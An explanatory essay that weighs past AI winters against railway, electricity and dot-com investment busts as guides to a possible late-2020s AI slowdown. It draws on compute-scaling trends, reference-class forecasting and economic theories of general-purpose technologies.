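# AI winters or technology busts: which past downturns best predict a late-2020s AI slowdown

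## What a winter, a plateau and continued progress would mean

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence dries up and research stalls. Fortune's *What previous AI winters can tell investors and executives* (2025) describes it as a decline in enthusiasm for machines that learn and think like people, along with a decline in investment. Researchers coined the term in the 1980s by analogy with nuclear winter. Two are usually counted, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. Talk of a third revived in the summer of 2025, and falling share prices have since encouraged it. By autumn 2026, shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, were 48% below their peak for the year, according to Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains*.

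People who forecast an AI slowdown in the late 2020s tend to start from one of two sets of past cases. One set is the AI winters. In the 1970s and 1980s, AI was a research field with little revenue that depended heavily on public money. Its leading figures had promised a great deal. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, forecast in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a human can. When results fell far short, sponsors withdrew. In the 1980s companies sold AI programs and special computers to run them, but that market also collapsed, leaving few paying customers to support the work.

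The other set consists of investment busts in technologies that already had paying users: Britain's railways in the 1840s, electricity between the world wars, and the internet and its telecoms networks around 2000. Investors put in more than the returns could justify, share prices collapsed and many companies failed, but most of the users, track and cable remained. Economists call railways, electricity and the internet general-purpose technologies, meaning that people use them across most of the economy, that they keep improving and that they prompt further inventions. Electricity, for example, lights kitchens and runs factories, and it made the electric washing machine possible.

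AI today has something of both. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, estimates that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, so AI is far more widely used than it was in 1974. But AI companies also spend heavily on research into better models, in the hope of gains that have yet to arrive, and research funding is what disappeared in the 1970s.

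### Money, use and progress

A slowdown can affect investment in AI, its use, or how fast the best models improve. Much of the confusion about AI winters comes from failing to distinguish between these.

Money here means what companies, governments and investors put into AI in a year. A large part of it is now capital spending, which goes on long-lived equipment and buildings, in this case chips and data centres. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, puts this spending at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Share prices, by contrast, reflect what investors expect, and they can halve within months while construction continues under the previous year's contracts.

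Use means how many people and firms rely on AI and for how much of their work. It usually lags behind what the models can do. Bengio and colleagues report that software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of release, whereas diagnostic systems that match humans in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. So if the best models stopped improving, hospitals would still spend years adopting existing systems.

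Progress, the third quantity, can be measured in several ways. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, found that the time horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

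### The outcomes and their thresholds

The table defines three outcomes by these quantities.

| Outcome | Money | Use | Research and the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI winter | Yearly AI investment falls by half or more from its peak | Stalls or shrinks for years | Research stalls or shrinks for years |
| Plateau | No condition | Holds or grows | The best models improve at less than half their 2024–2026 rate for two years or more |
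| Continued progress | No condition, whatever share prices do | No condition | The best models keep improving at half their 2024–2026 rate or faster |

A financial bust is a steep fall in share prices and funding for a technology. It has no row in the table because it can happen during a winter, a plateau or continued progress.

The thresholds are this reference's own, except for the 50% fall in investment. That comes from Erich Grunewald, an AI governance researcher, who in 2023 defined a winter as a drop of at least 50% in annual global AI investment and gave it a 5% chance by 2030. This test is too broad on its own. One reader objected at the time that the dot-com bust would probably meet it, though internet use kept growing after 2002 and hardly anyone would call those years an internet winter. Grunewald agreed that the definition was permissive. His own figures also show that corporate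 investment in AI fell by 49% from 2014 to 2015, when research on neural networks was flourishing. The definition of a winter here therefore also requires research and use to stall or shrink for years.

AI progress is usually measured in doublings, so "half the rate" means that each doubling takes twice as long. If the time horizon doubled every four months during 2024–2026, half that rate would be a doubling every eight months, slightly slower than the seven-month average that METR found for 2019–2025. A plateau could therefore be as mild as a return to roughly the pace of the early 2020s, which few people at the time found slow. The two-year condition keeps a single disappointing release from counting as a plateau.

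The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich economies, divides the possibilities differently, into four scenarios for 2030 in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Bengio and colleagues, who reproduce the scenarios, judge all four plausible and find little agreement among experts on which is most likely. "Progress continues" and "progress accelerates" both count as continued progress in this report, and "progress slows" could fall on either side of the halfway mark. "Progress stalls" is a severe plateau, since the models' abilities remain largely unchanged. According to The Northlines, a regional newspaper, people would keep spreading and applying existing AI in that scenario. The OECD's historical parallel is passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Air travel kept growing for decades afterwards.

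None of the OECD's four scenarios is a winter. They describe what AI systems can do, and a large drop in investment appears only as one possible cause of a stall.

The table doesn't cover every possible outcome. If investment dropped by a third, use shrank and the models barely improved, the result would not meet the definition of a winter or a plateau, although most people living through it would probably call it a winter.

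### Why progress has followed spending

Developers improve AI models with more compute (the amount of calculation available for training, testing and running them), better algorithms and more data. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives a figure of fourfold. Both rates are faster than the growth of mobile phone adoption in its fastest years, when it doubled annually.

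More compute lets developers train larger models on more data. Each tenfold increase in training compute has tended to improve performance by a regular amount across many kinds of task. This pattern has held as models grew a millionfold, but it is empirical and could fail beyond the range researchers have tested. After training, more compute lets a model work through more intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers also use compute to run experiments that test ideas for better algorithms. Because compute contributes in all these ways, some forecasters tie progress directly to it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons.

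Cheaper chips account for only a small part of the growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar of AI chips provides rises about 30% a year, so a developer on a fixed budget would get about 1.3 times as much new compute each year. OpenAI increased its computing power about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, mostly by spending more. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified to a 2026 compute budget of $50 billion, about three times the previous year's.

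Budgets cannot keep growing like that for long. The leading developers have recently outgrown the rest of the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and grew a third faster than the world total, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, they could grow little faster than chip production. To keep up fourfold growth, the whole industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, even after allowing for better chips. From $1 trillion in 2027, doubling alone gives $4 trillion in 2029 and $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI itself starts to speed up the economy dramatically. Vladimir Nesov similarly argues in *Slowdown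 After 2028* that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success.

Long building times also slow progress. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a developer can rent a modest number of chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new advanced chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between plan and product. These longer waits delay each round of investment, because investors unsure of their returns would rather see what one round earns before they pay for the next. On current trends, one laboratory would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the longer waits would delay this until around 2035. The estimate is rough. xAI, Elon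 Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI says the effect could be about half as large as it estimates.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, however, argues that growth could continue to the end of the decade, and Bengio and colleagues likewise find no hard limit in chips or energy before about 2030. But *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible causes of a slowdown, and Bengio and colleagues call uncertainty over future investment a major reason why AI capabilities in the coming years are hard to predict. Past investment downturns are therefore relevant to whether AI progress will slow.

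Installed computing capacity can keep growing while capital spending shrinks, because each year's spending adds to the stock of working equipment. For example, a hypothetical developer that buys a million chips a year, each good for five years, has three million after three years. If it then halves its purchases, it ends the fourth year with three and a half million. Epoch AI expects no "wall" even if spending goes flat, because the stock would keep growing for years, new chips are better than old ones, and companies can still do research with the compute they have. The 1974 downturn was different because a laboratory that loses half its grant loses much of its research at once. However, running chips requires money for power and staff, and a developer that rents them, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, can lose access when its funding fails.

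### Who needs the answer

The question is whether past AI winters or past technology busts are the better guide to an AI slowdown in the late 2020s, and whether the better guide points to a winter, a plateau or continued progress. Which answer is useful depends on who needs it.

Investors care most about the financial bust, but they can lose heavily in any of the three outcomes. An opinion column, NDTV Profit's *The AI Trade is Done*, predicts that the makers of AI will become something like utilities, as railway and electricity companies did, while the lasting fortunes go to firms that use AI. It compares AI to refrigeration, which helped make Coke and Pepsi global brands. If that is right, the same decade would be bad for a fund that holds AI developers and good for a drinks company that uses their models.

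A plateau may be only a mild disappointment for users. A hospital that has just begun to read scans with AI needs the service to stay available at an affordable price, but it can wait some years for a better model. A winter would be more worrying because the hospital's supplier might close.

People who forecast AI capabilities, including officials deciding how soon safety rules must be ready, care most about whether progress falls below half its recent rate. A crash in share prices matters to them to the extent that it cuts the compute available to developers, and the cut may take years to affect the models' capabilities.

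## How a past case becomes a forecast

People who plan a project usually forecast it from their own plans, such as the tasks ahead, the staff and the likely snags. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo called this the inside view and warned that it makes forecasts too optimistic, because people treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The alternative is the outside view, or reference-class forecasting, which starts from how similar cases turned out. Those similar cases are the reference class, and the share of them with a given outcome is that outcome's base rate.

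*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the standard illustration, which comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's own career. Kahneman's team was writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools and guessed it would need between 18 and 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had given up, and that the rest had taken between seven and ten years. The team pressed on anyway and finished eight years later. In an extract published by McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year forecast "surely a fluke". He claims only that a well-chosen class of past cases shows roughly where the answer lies.

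### Choose, count, adjust

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) sets out the method in five steps, which amount to choosing a class of similar past cases, estimating the spread of outcomes within it, and adjusting for the case at hand. Flyvbjerg says the class must be broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison.

The adjustment has a formula:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

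Here r measures how well the forecaster's predictions match outcomes, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books average 4,000. If the publisher can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, r is about 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. A publisher with no skill should forecast 4,000 for every book of this kind.

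Nobody has a long enough record of forecasts about AI booms to calculate r, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky suggest estimating it by ranking the problem among others whose predictability is known, with tomorrow's temperature near the top and share prices near the bottom. The end of an investment boom surely belongs near share prices. If so, r is low, and a forecaster who knows a lot about AI should still stay fairly close to the base rate.

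Under Kahneman and Tversky's formula, a forecaster with an r of 0.4 should narrow the range of outcomes seen in the class by only 8%. Most people narrow it far more. When researchers ask people for ranges that should contain the true answer 98% of the time, the answer typically falls outside them more than a quarter of the time.

The method has worked best where records are plentiful. In Flyvbjerg's database of transport projects, rail lines cost 45% more than forecast on average and attracted about half the expected passengers. Forecasts did not improve over the decades he could check. In 2004 the British government decided to use such records to correct its appraisals of large transport projects. An AI boom is much harder to forecast this way. Kahneman and Tversky listed the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 among problems so nearly unique that past outcomes offer little help,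 and they said that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. Flyvbjerg concedes that good reference classes are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that forecasts based on precedent can miss outcomes more extreme than any before.

Kahneman and Tversky suggest changing the unit to make unlike cases easier to compare. For example, percentage cost overruns are easier to compare across industries than development costs. Similarly, the number of pounds Victorians spent on railways is of little use in forecasting data centre investment, but the percentage by which yearly investment fell from its peak can be compared across both.

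### One boom, many classes

Every case belongs to many classes. A fifty-year-old man may be a smoker, a keen runner and the son of parents who lived to ninety, and an insurer would estimate a different life expectancy from each fact. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Today's AI boom likewise belongs with past AI booms, infrastructure booms and stock market booms, and each class has its own base rate.

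Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every account of probability that gives real guidance on what to believe, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. He proposes treating every probability as conditional, so that an AI winter has a chance only given that AI is a case of a particular kind. Hájek admits that someone who has to act must still decide which conditional chance to act on.

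Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that purely statistical tools cannot settle that choice for an individual case, and a late-2020s AI slowdown is one. They argue that the problem eases for someone who makes a great many predictions at once, as a bank does when it scores loan applicants.

### Booms, not busts

The usual debate over AI winters and technology busts is also flawed because both classes are defined by how their members ended. The base rate of a bad ending is 100% in each, so neither class can be used to estimate how often booms end badly, just as a list of bankrupt restaurants can't be used to estimate how often restaurants fail.

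A usable reference class has to include cases that looked alike before anyone knew how they would end. The candidates here are AI booms and infrastructure booms, which are periods of fast-rising investment in AI or in technologies such as railways, electricity and the internet. Lists of these booms may still overrepresent crashes, because historians write more about booms that crashed than about ones that faded quietly.

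Past busts show how far AI spending might fall if investment collapses, how long it might stay down and whether people would keep using the technology, but they cannot show how likely a collapse is.

### Arithmetic with two or three cases

There have been very few AI booms. If both of the early ones ended in winters, the base rate is two in two, or 100%, which is far too confident for two cases. Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule is more cautious. If an outcome occurred k times in n cases, the chance that it occurs in the next case is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The rule follows from assuming that, before seeing any cases, every underlying chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. In effect it adds two imaginary cases to the record, one with the outcome and one without.

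| How the booms are counted | Winters (k) | Booms (n) | Chance for the next boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both early booms ended in winters | 2 | 2 | 3/4 = 75% |
| Only one of them did | 1 | 2 | 2/4 = 50% |
| Both did, but the deep-learning boom of the 2010s did not | 2 | 3 | 3/5 = 60% |

The figure is 50% if the funding cuts of the 1970s were not really a winter, which is open to dispute. It is 60% if the 2010s boom in deep learning (AI built on large neural networks) is counted as complete. But if that boom is still running today, it is the case being forecast and can't also be used as evidence, so the figure goes back to 75%.

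So one decision about a single case moves the answer by 15 to 25 percentage points. The imaginary cases also matter a lot, because they make up half the record when n is two. Even if the rule's assumptions hold, two winters in two booms leave the underlying rate very uncertain, with a 90% chance that it lies between 37% and 98%.

Another approach is to estimate how often winters begin per year. The field is about 70 years old and two winters began in that time, which is 2.9% a year. At that rate, the chance that at least one winter begins in any four-year span is 1 − (1 − 2/70)⁴, or about 11%. Laplace's rule, applied to years, raises this to about 15%.

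These figures are much lower than 60% or 75% because they give the chance that a winter starts in a randomly chosen four-year period in the history of AI, including years when the field was already in a winter or there was no boom. The boom counts give the chance that a boom already under way ends in a winter at any date, so they would include a collapse in 2040, which is too late to be a late-2020s winter.

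A forecast for the late 2020s estimates the chance that a boom will end within a set period, so the base rate should count only boom years. If AI's booms ran from 1956 to 1974, from 1980 to 1987 and from 2012 until now, there have been two winters in 39 boom years. The chance of a winter starting within four years is then about 19% at a yearly rate of 2/39, or 25% by Laplace's rule. Few historians would call all of 1956 to 1974 a boom, and counting fewer boom years would raise these figures. Even so, 25% seems a fairer starting point from AI's own history than 11% or 75%.

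### Combining the classes

A forecaster who cannot choose between AI booms and infrastructure booms can use both. The chance of an outcome is the sum, over the classes, of each class's weight times the frequency of the outcome within it:

chance = (weight of class A × frequency in A) + (weight of class B × frequency in B) + …

The weights add up to 1. As an illustration, take the 60% for AI booms and suppose that none of three infrastructure booms (railways, electricity and the internet) ended in a winter, so Laplace's rule gives 1/5, or 20%. Equal weights then give 40%. Putting 70% of the weight on infrastructure booms gives 32%, and putting 70% on AI booms gives 48%. None of these figures is the chance of a winter by a particular date, and the 20% comes entirely from the imaginary winter that Laplace's rule adds.

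The weight given to each past case should depend on the causes it shares with the present one. Lovallo and Kahneman gave an example in 2003, quoted in *The outside view*, an online teaching chapter. A chemical company plans to use a new process to make olefins, a basic ingredient of plastics. Its managers will probably compare the planned plant with existing olefin plants, but they may do better to look at plants of any kind that used a new process, because the novelty of the technology may affect the result more than the product does.

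An AI downturn depends largely on who pays, why they would stop and what survives when they do. A government agency can stop funding research when it no longer looks promising. Customers stop paying for a working service when it is no longer worth the price, while lenders may stop because interest rates rise or a borrower defaults, even if customers are happy. A closed laboratory leaves papers and scattered staff, whereas a bankrupt railway leaves track that a new owner can use. A forecast should give more weight to the class of past cases that best matches today's boom on these points. It should give very little weight to the fact that both periods called their subject "artificial intelligence", or that two share-price charts have the same shape.

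Knowing what causes a trend can also help forecasters anticipate a break that the record alone would not show. Computer chip speeds rose for decades until about 2004, when leaking current made further gains impractical. In the discussion under *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), a researcher who reviewed the semiconductor industry's forecasts reported that engineers had flagged the problem years ahead and dated it to 2003–2005. But the researcher found no one who had firmly predicted that speeds would stall, and the industry's official targets stayed far too optimistic until 2007.

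The formula weights each class by the odds that it is the right one, but AI may be partly a case of each. The same discussion cites Monteith and colleagues (2011), who found that averaging statistical models on the assumption that only one is correct did worse in tests than allowing for combinations. An AI company's research could lose its funding, as in the 1970s, while its existing models kept their users, as the railways did. An average of winters and railway busts could easily understate the chance of such a plateau.

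### Choosing the class that suits the conclusion

Critics of the method doubt that anyone chooses classes so carefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this problem "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). His example was the idea that AI might one day improve itself rapidly. One writer grouped it with prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with the arrival of farming and industry, and projected an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky could have picked the origin of life. In his view, people often search for a class that supports what they already believe, then present the result as neutral statistics. The AI debate is open to the same problem, since a pessimist can cite 1974 and an optimist can cite the internet.

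Yudkowsky accepts base rates when the past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, as with a student's record of late homework. AI booms fit this condition poorly, because no earlier one had nearly as many users as today's. In such cases, he prefers to reason from causes and settle for vague predictions. Hanson replied that he had never meant his projection to end the argument, and that people should compare the categories they rely on, including how well each has worked for past forecasters. Publishing the forecast from every plausible category also makes it harder to pick one for the forecast it gives.

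Historical comparisons can mislead even when no one has a motive to distort them. In *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of American decisions on Vietnam, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong found that policymakers tended to pick analogies for their surface likeness and to keep them even after colleagues pointed out the differences. In 1965, officials who wanted to send troops cited Korea and the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, while George Ball, who opposed escalation, cited the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. A single story can also outweigh success rates. Freymuth and Ronan (2004), whose work *The outside view* also describes, offered people a treatment for an invented disease along with a story about one patient. Only 39% chose a treatment that worked 90% of the time when the patient in the story did badly, while 78% chose one that worked 30% of the time when the patient did well.

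The remedy is to use more cases, and some evidence supports this. According to the same chapter, Lovallo and colleagues (2012) found that an outside view of private equity investments did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision-maker.

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that "outside view" once meant reference-class forecasting but now also covers trend lines, deference to experts and a feeling that something sounds too strange. He guesses that only about a fifth of the term's uses involve a reference class, while the rest benefit from the method's reputation without using it. He also objects to forecasts that blend several methods with weights chosen by intuition. That objection applies to the formula above if nobody can explain why infrastructure booms get 70% of the weight, because the result then rests on intuition.

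A reviewer of the essay replied that misuse is a poor reason to drop a useful term, and that people could simply be asked what they mean. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal sensible but still favored dropping the term. His replacement terms fit the AI case well. He calls a comparison based on few cases or loose similarities an analogy, and reserves "reference class" for larger sets of more similar cases. By that standard, Flyvbjerg's transport projects are a reference class, while the two early AI booms are an analogy.

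## What economic theory says about technology booms

A forecaster who weights past cases by their causes needs a theory of what drives a boom and what ends it. Economists have proposed several, mostly to explain electricity, computers or the internet. These theories are therefore more useful for technologies with paying users than for the publicly funded AI research of the 1970s.

### Inventions by users

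Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the standard account of general-purpose technologies in a 1995 paper. In their model, one industry improves the technology, as chip makers do, and many others use it. Users gain little from buying the technology until they invent something that puts it to use. Hearing-aid makers, for instance, had to design a new kind of hearing aid before they could benefit from transistors.

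Better chips make it more profitable to design new devices, and more devices make it more profitable to improve chips. But neither chip makers nor device makers earn the full value of what they add. A hearing-aid maker enlarges the market for transistors, which leads to better transistors for radio makers, who pay it nothing. A chip maker can't charge its customers for everything they gain. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that both sides invent too little and too late.

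Their model has no share prices or lenders, so it can't produce a financial bust. But it suggests that a bust could do lasting harm if users cut their own development budgets, because the supplier would then earn less from its next improvement and might put it off.

Later work also modeled the timing of growth. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, output and productivity grow slowly or even fall until the economy has built enough complementary inputs, and then growth picks up. In Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996), *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, industries adopt the technology one after another. Each adoption sets off a slow phase and then a fast phase, and sustained growth comes only at the end. So a disappointing year for AI in hospitals could coincide with rapid gains in software. The historical evidence comes from very few episodes. Jovanovic and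 Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared the American economy's response to electricity and to information technology, and found a stronger productivity slowdown with information technology.

### The wait for productivity

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used the history of electricity to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity jumped only in the 1920s.

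Factory design explains much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. Owners who simply replaced the engine with a large motor saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. That usually required a new factory, so firms with serviceable old ones waited. David attributed roughly half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

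The forty-year delay probably does not apply to AI. Software developers adopted coding assistants far faster, and using them does not require replacing buildings. Firms still have to change procedures, retrain staff and decide who checks the output.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed a theory of measurement called the productivity J-curve. They argue that a general-purpose technology needs "larger intangible and often unmeasured investments" before it reaches its potential (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2019). Suppose a firm of 100 people makes 100 units a year and moves ten people to redesigning its work around AI. If output falls to 90, measured productivity falls 10%, because official statistics don't count the redesign as output. If the firm later makes 120 units with the same 100 people, the statistics show a large gain but leave out the earlier investment that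 produced part of it. Measured productivity falls and then rises, in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be about 16% above the official level if the intangible investment that goes with computers and software were counted. They inferred the value of that investment from companies' stock market prices, so inflated share prices during a boom would make it look larger than it is. The J-curve is also hard to refute while it is happening, because a technology that will never pay off produces the same early dip in measured productivity.

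### Installation, crash, deployment

Carlota Perez, a scholar of innovation, gives finance a central role in her account of technology booms. In *Finance and technical change* (Perez, 2004), she counts five technological revolutions of about half a century each. They began in 1771 (factories and canals), 1829 (steam and railways), 1875 (steel and electricity), 1908 (oil and cars) and 1971 (microelectronics).

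Carlota Perez assumes that production capital, meaning a firm's equipment, skills and suppliers, can't easily leave the technology it serves, while financial capital can move to whatever promises the best short-term return. When an old set of technologies runs out of profitable improvements, investors with idle money look for something new and back newcomers that a cautious banker would refuse. During this installation period, they test the technology, build its infrastructure and eventually build too much of it. After the crash that follows, producers take over the lead from financiers, and the technology spreads through the whole economy in what Perez calls deployment.

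Deployment doesn't happen automatically. In *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025), Perez says that governments shaped every past golden age, such as the Victorian boom of 1850–1873 and the post-war boom of 1950–1973, by regulating monopolies and finance and by spending on infrastructure, education and welfare. She thinks governments let speculation continue instead after the crashes of 2000 and 2008.

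Applying the scheme to AI requires deciding whether AI is a new revolution or part of an existing one. Alhambra Partners, an investment firm, treats AI as a new revolution nearing the end of its frenzy, and guesses that the odds of a crash are 60%. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) summarises an article in which Perez instead calls AI a development within the computing revolution that began in the 1970s, and possibly its third leap, after the microprocessor and the internet. On that dating, today's boom belongs to a revolution that is already about 55 years old, so the deployment period is overdue and the scheme does not predict another frenzy.

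### Share prices that fall because the technology succeeds

Perez links crashes to speculation. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi (2009) set out to show that prices could rise and collapse even if every investor were rational. Their model economy has a large old sector and a tiny new one that tries out a new technology. Nobody knows how much the technology would raise productivity, but people learn by watching the new sector. After eight years, they decide whether to switch the whole economy to the technology, which is irreversible and costs a tenth of the economy's capital. They switch only if the expected gain is at least about four percentage points a year in the basic version.

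At first, uncertainty makes the new firms more valuable, because growth compounds. If a firm is equally likely to grow by 0% or 20% a year for ten years, £100 invested in it becomes £360 on average, against £259 at a certain 10%. While the technology stays small, its failure would barely affect people's total wealth. Once the whole economy relies on it, a failure would make everybody poorer at once, and investors pay less for shares that do badly in hard times. In the model, uncertainty changes the logarithm of the ratio of share price to book value (roughly, the value of the firm's assets) by:

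- +½A²σ² if the technology stays small
- (½ − γ)A²σ² if the economy adopts it

Here σ measures how uncertain people still are, A grows with the time remaining, and γ measures how much people dislike risk. Pástor and Veronesi set γ at 4, so the effect changes from positive to strongly negative. With their other parameter values, the ratio for a technology that just clears the hurdle is roughly a sixth of the ratio for one that just misses it.

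In the model, good news about a technology raises expected profits, which pushes share prices up, but it also makes adoption more likely and the shares riskier, which pushes prices down. The profits matter more at first and the risk matters more near adoption, so prices rise and then fall while the technology keeps doing well. After the fall, the whole economy uses the technology and productivity rises. Investors never expect the crash. It appears in hindsight among the technologies that were adopted, about 2% of the 50,000 simulated.

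Pástor and Veronesi found similar patterns in American data. The volatility of the technology-heavy Nasdaq index tripled between 1997 and 2002. The index hit bottom in 2002, when they say large-scale adoption of the internet began, and American productivity growth then sped up. Railway shares fell more than other shares up to 1857, soon after the lines began spreading west of the Mississippi. These tests are fairly lenient, because the researchers dated adoption largely from the behaviour of the markets they were trying to explain.

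Commentators have applied Pástor and Veronesi's model to AI shares, as Fox did in *This Is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025). But Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with the original code and found that the crash depends on a fixed date for deciding whether to adopt the technology. Near that date, a little good news can change the expected decision from never adopting to adopting now, so all the risk arrives at once. If people can adopt whenever they like, each piece of good news brings adoption only slightly closer, so risk builds up gradually and share prices rise throughout. Pástor and Veronesi had also solved this version, but they reported only the ratio of price to book value, which falls because book value grows faster than the share price. Gutierrez and Ready could produce a crash without a fixed date only under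 settings they consider implausible.

Gutierrez and Ready also checked profits. If adoption had caused the dot-com crash, profits should have kept rising while share prices fell, but the two fell together. For AI companies, both rose from October 2022 to December 2025. Gutierrez and Ready conclude that if AI shares crash, approaching adoption is unlikely to be the reason.

Nvidia's sales were still rising in 2026, with record revenue of $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year (Wang and Chen, 2026, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*). If share prices fell while sales kept growing, that would fit Pástor and Veronesi's account better than the dot-com crash does. It would fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that investors expect customers to cut their orders the following year.

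### Booms that grow until demand collapses

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, reach a darker result. For a single product they track supply x, demand y and investment z:

- change in supply = bz − dx
- change in demand = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy
- change in investment = αxy − cz

Sales, αxy, use up demand and attract investment, which builds supply. Demand then recovers towards the size of the market, u, at a speed set by r. The rates b, c and d are fixed. With the chosen values, the product never takes off if α is below 0.001. The market settles down if α is between 0.001 and about 0.005, and swings between boom and bust indefinitely if α is higher.

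The model then links ten technologies, each to five others on average, so that growth in one enlarges the markets of its neighbours. Strong links cause irregular booms and busts even when α is only 0.001. Because the potential market keeps growing, demand recovers quickly and draws in a new rush of investment. Each boom and each bust is therefore generally larger than the last, and eventually demand falls to zero.

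Roman and Bertolotti chose their model's values to illustrate typical behaviour, not by fitting them to data on AI investment. They compared the resulting curves by eye with trends in computer chips, the progress of language models and 6.1 million trades in NFTs, which are digital certificates of ownership. The match with NFTs is the closest, but most AI customers are buying a service, whereas many NFT buyers hoped to resell. They consider a new AI winter plausible but not inevitable, and give no date or probability.

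The model also makes it hard to separate causes. For simplicity, α sets both how fast sales attract investment and how fast they use up demand, so the instability attributed to "too much investment" comes partly from sales using up demand. In the simplest version, y can stand for a technology's performance, its output or the demand for it, so the model cannot easily represent a plateau, in which use grows while performance stalls.

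### Why use outlasts the crash, and what happens to progress

In every account except the network model, the technology spreads after any crash because costs come before benefits. Companies pay for track, power stations or data centres at the start, while users need years to reorganise. Investors who expected quick returns sell their shares, and lenders want their money back, but the equipment and the users' inventions remain. New owners can often buy the equipment cheaply and charge less for using it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, David, and Brynjolfsson and his colleagues explain only the delay, so their work implies a financial bust only if investors are impatient or in debt. Perez assumes that they are impatient. Pástor and Veronesi's model can produce a bust without impatience, but it requires the fixed decision date.

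The models mostly leave out how fast the technology improves. Pástor and Veronesi treat the productivity gain as a fixed number that people gradually discover. Perez expects improvement to slow as a revolution matures but gives no rate. The J-curve concerns the firms that use a technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg come closest, since in their model demand from users pays for improvements, but they don't say how much a fall in demand would slow improvement.

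This gap matters more for AI than it did for railways. Railways could carry more passengers for decades on much the same track, whereas much of AI developers' progress depends on new spending on compute. Most of these theories imply that people keep using a technology after a crash, so they make an AI winter look less likely than a financial bust, but a forecaster can't use them to tell whether AI progress would plateau or continue.

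### Hindsight and hand-picked cases

Critics object that people recognise a general-purpose technology only after it has spread. If the definition includes wide use, it follows that such technologies survive their busts. Airships, which Pástor and Veronesi mention as a technology that never reached large-scale adoption, do not appear on lists of general-purpose technologies.

Patents may give early signs of which inventions will become general-purpose technologies (GPTs). In *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, Hall and Trajtenberg scored three million American patents granted between 1967 and 1999 on measures such as how often later patents cited them and how general their influence was. Most of the twenty patents they selected from the top scorers concerned information and communications technology, especially internet transactions and object-oriented software. The method still relies on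 some hindsight because it uses citations up to 2002, and a boom can itself fill a field with patents.

A better reply is that people already use AI widely. Gutierrez and Ready cite a survey in which about 70% of firms were actively incorporating it. No such survey would have found wide use in 1974 or 1987. This supports the forecast that use would survive a crash, but it doesn't show whether today's developers would survive one.

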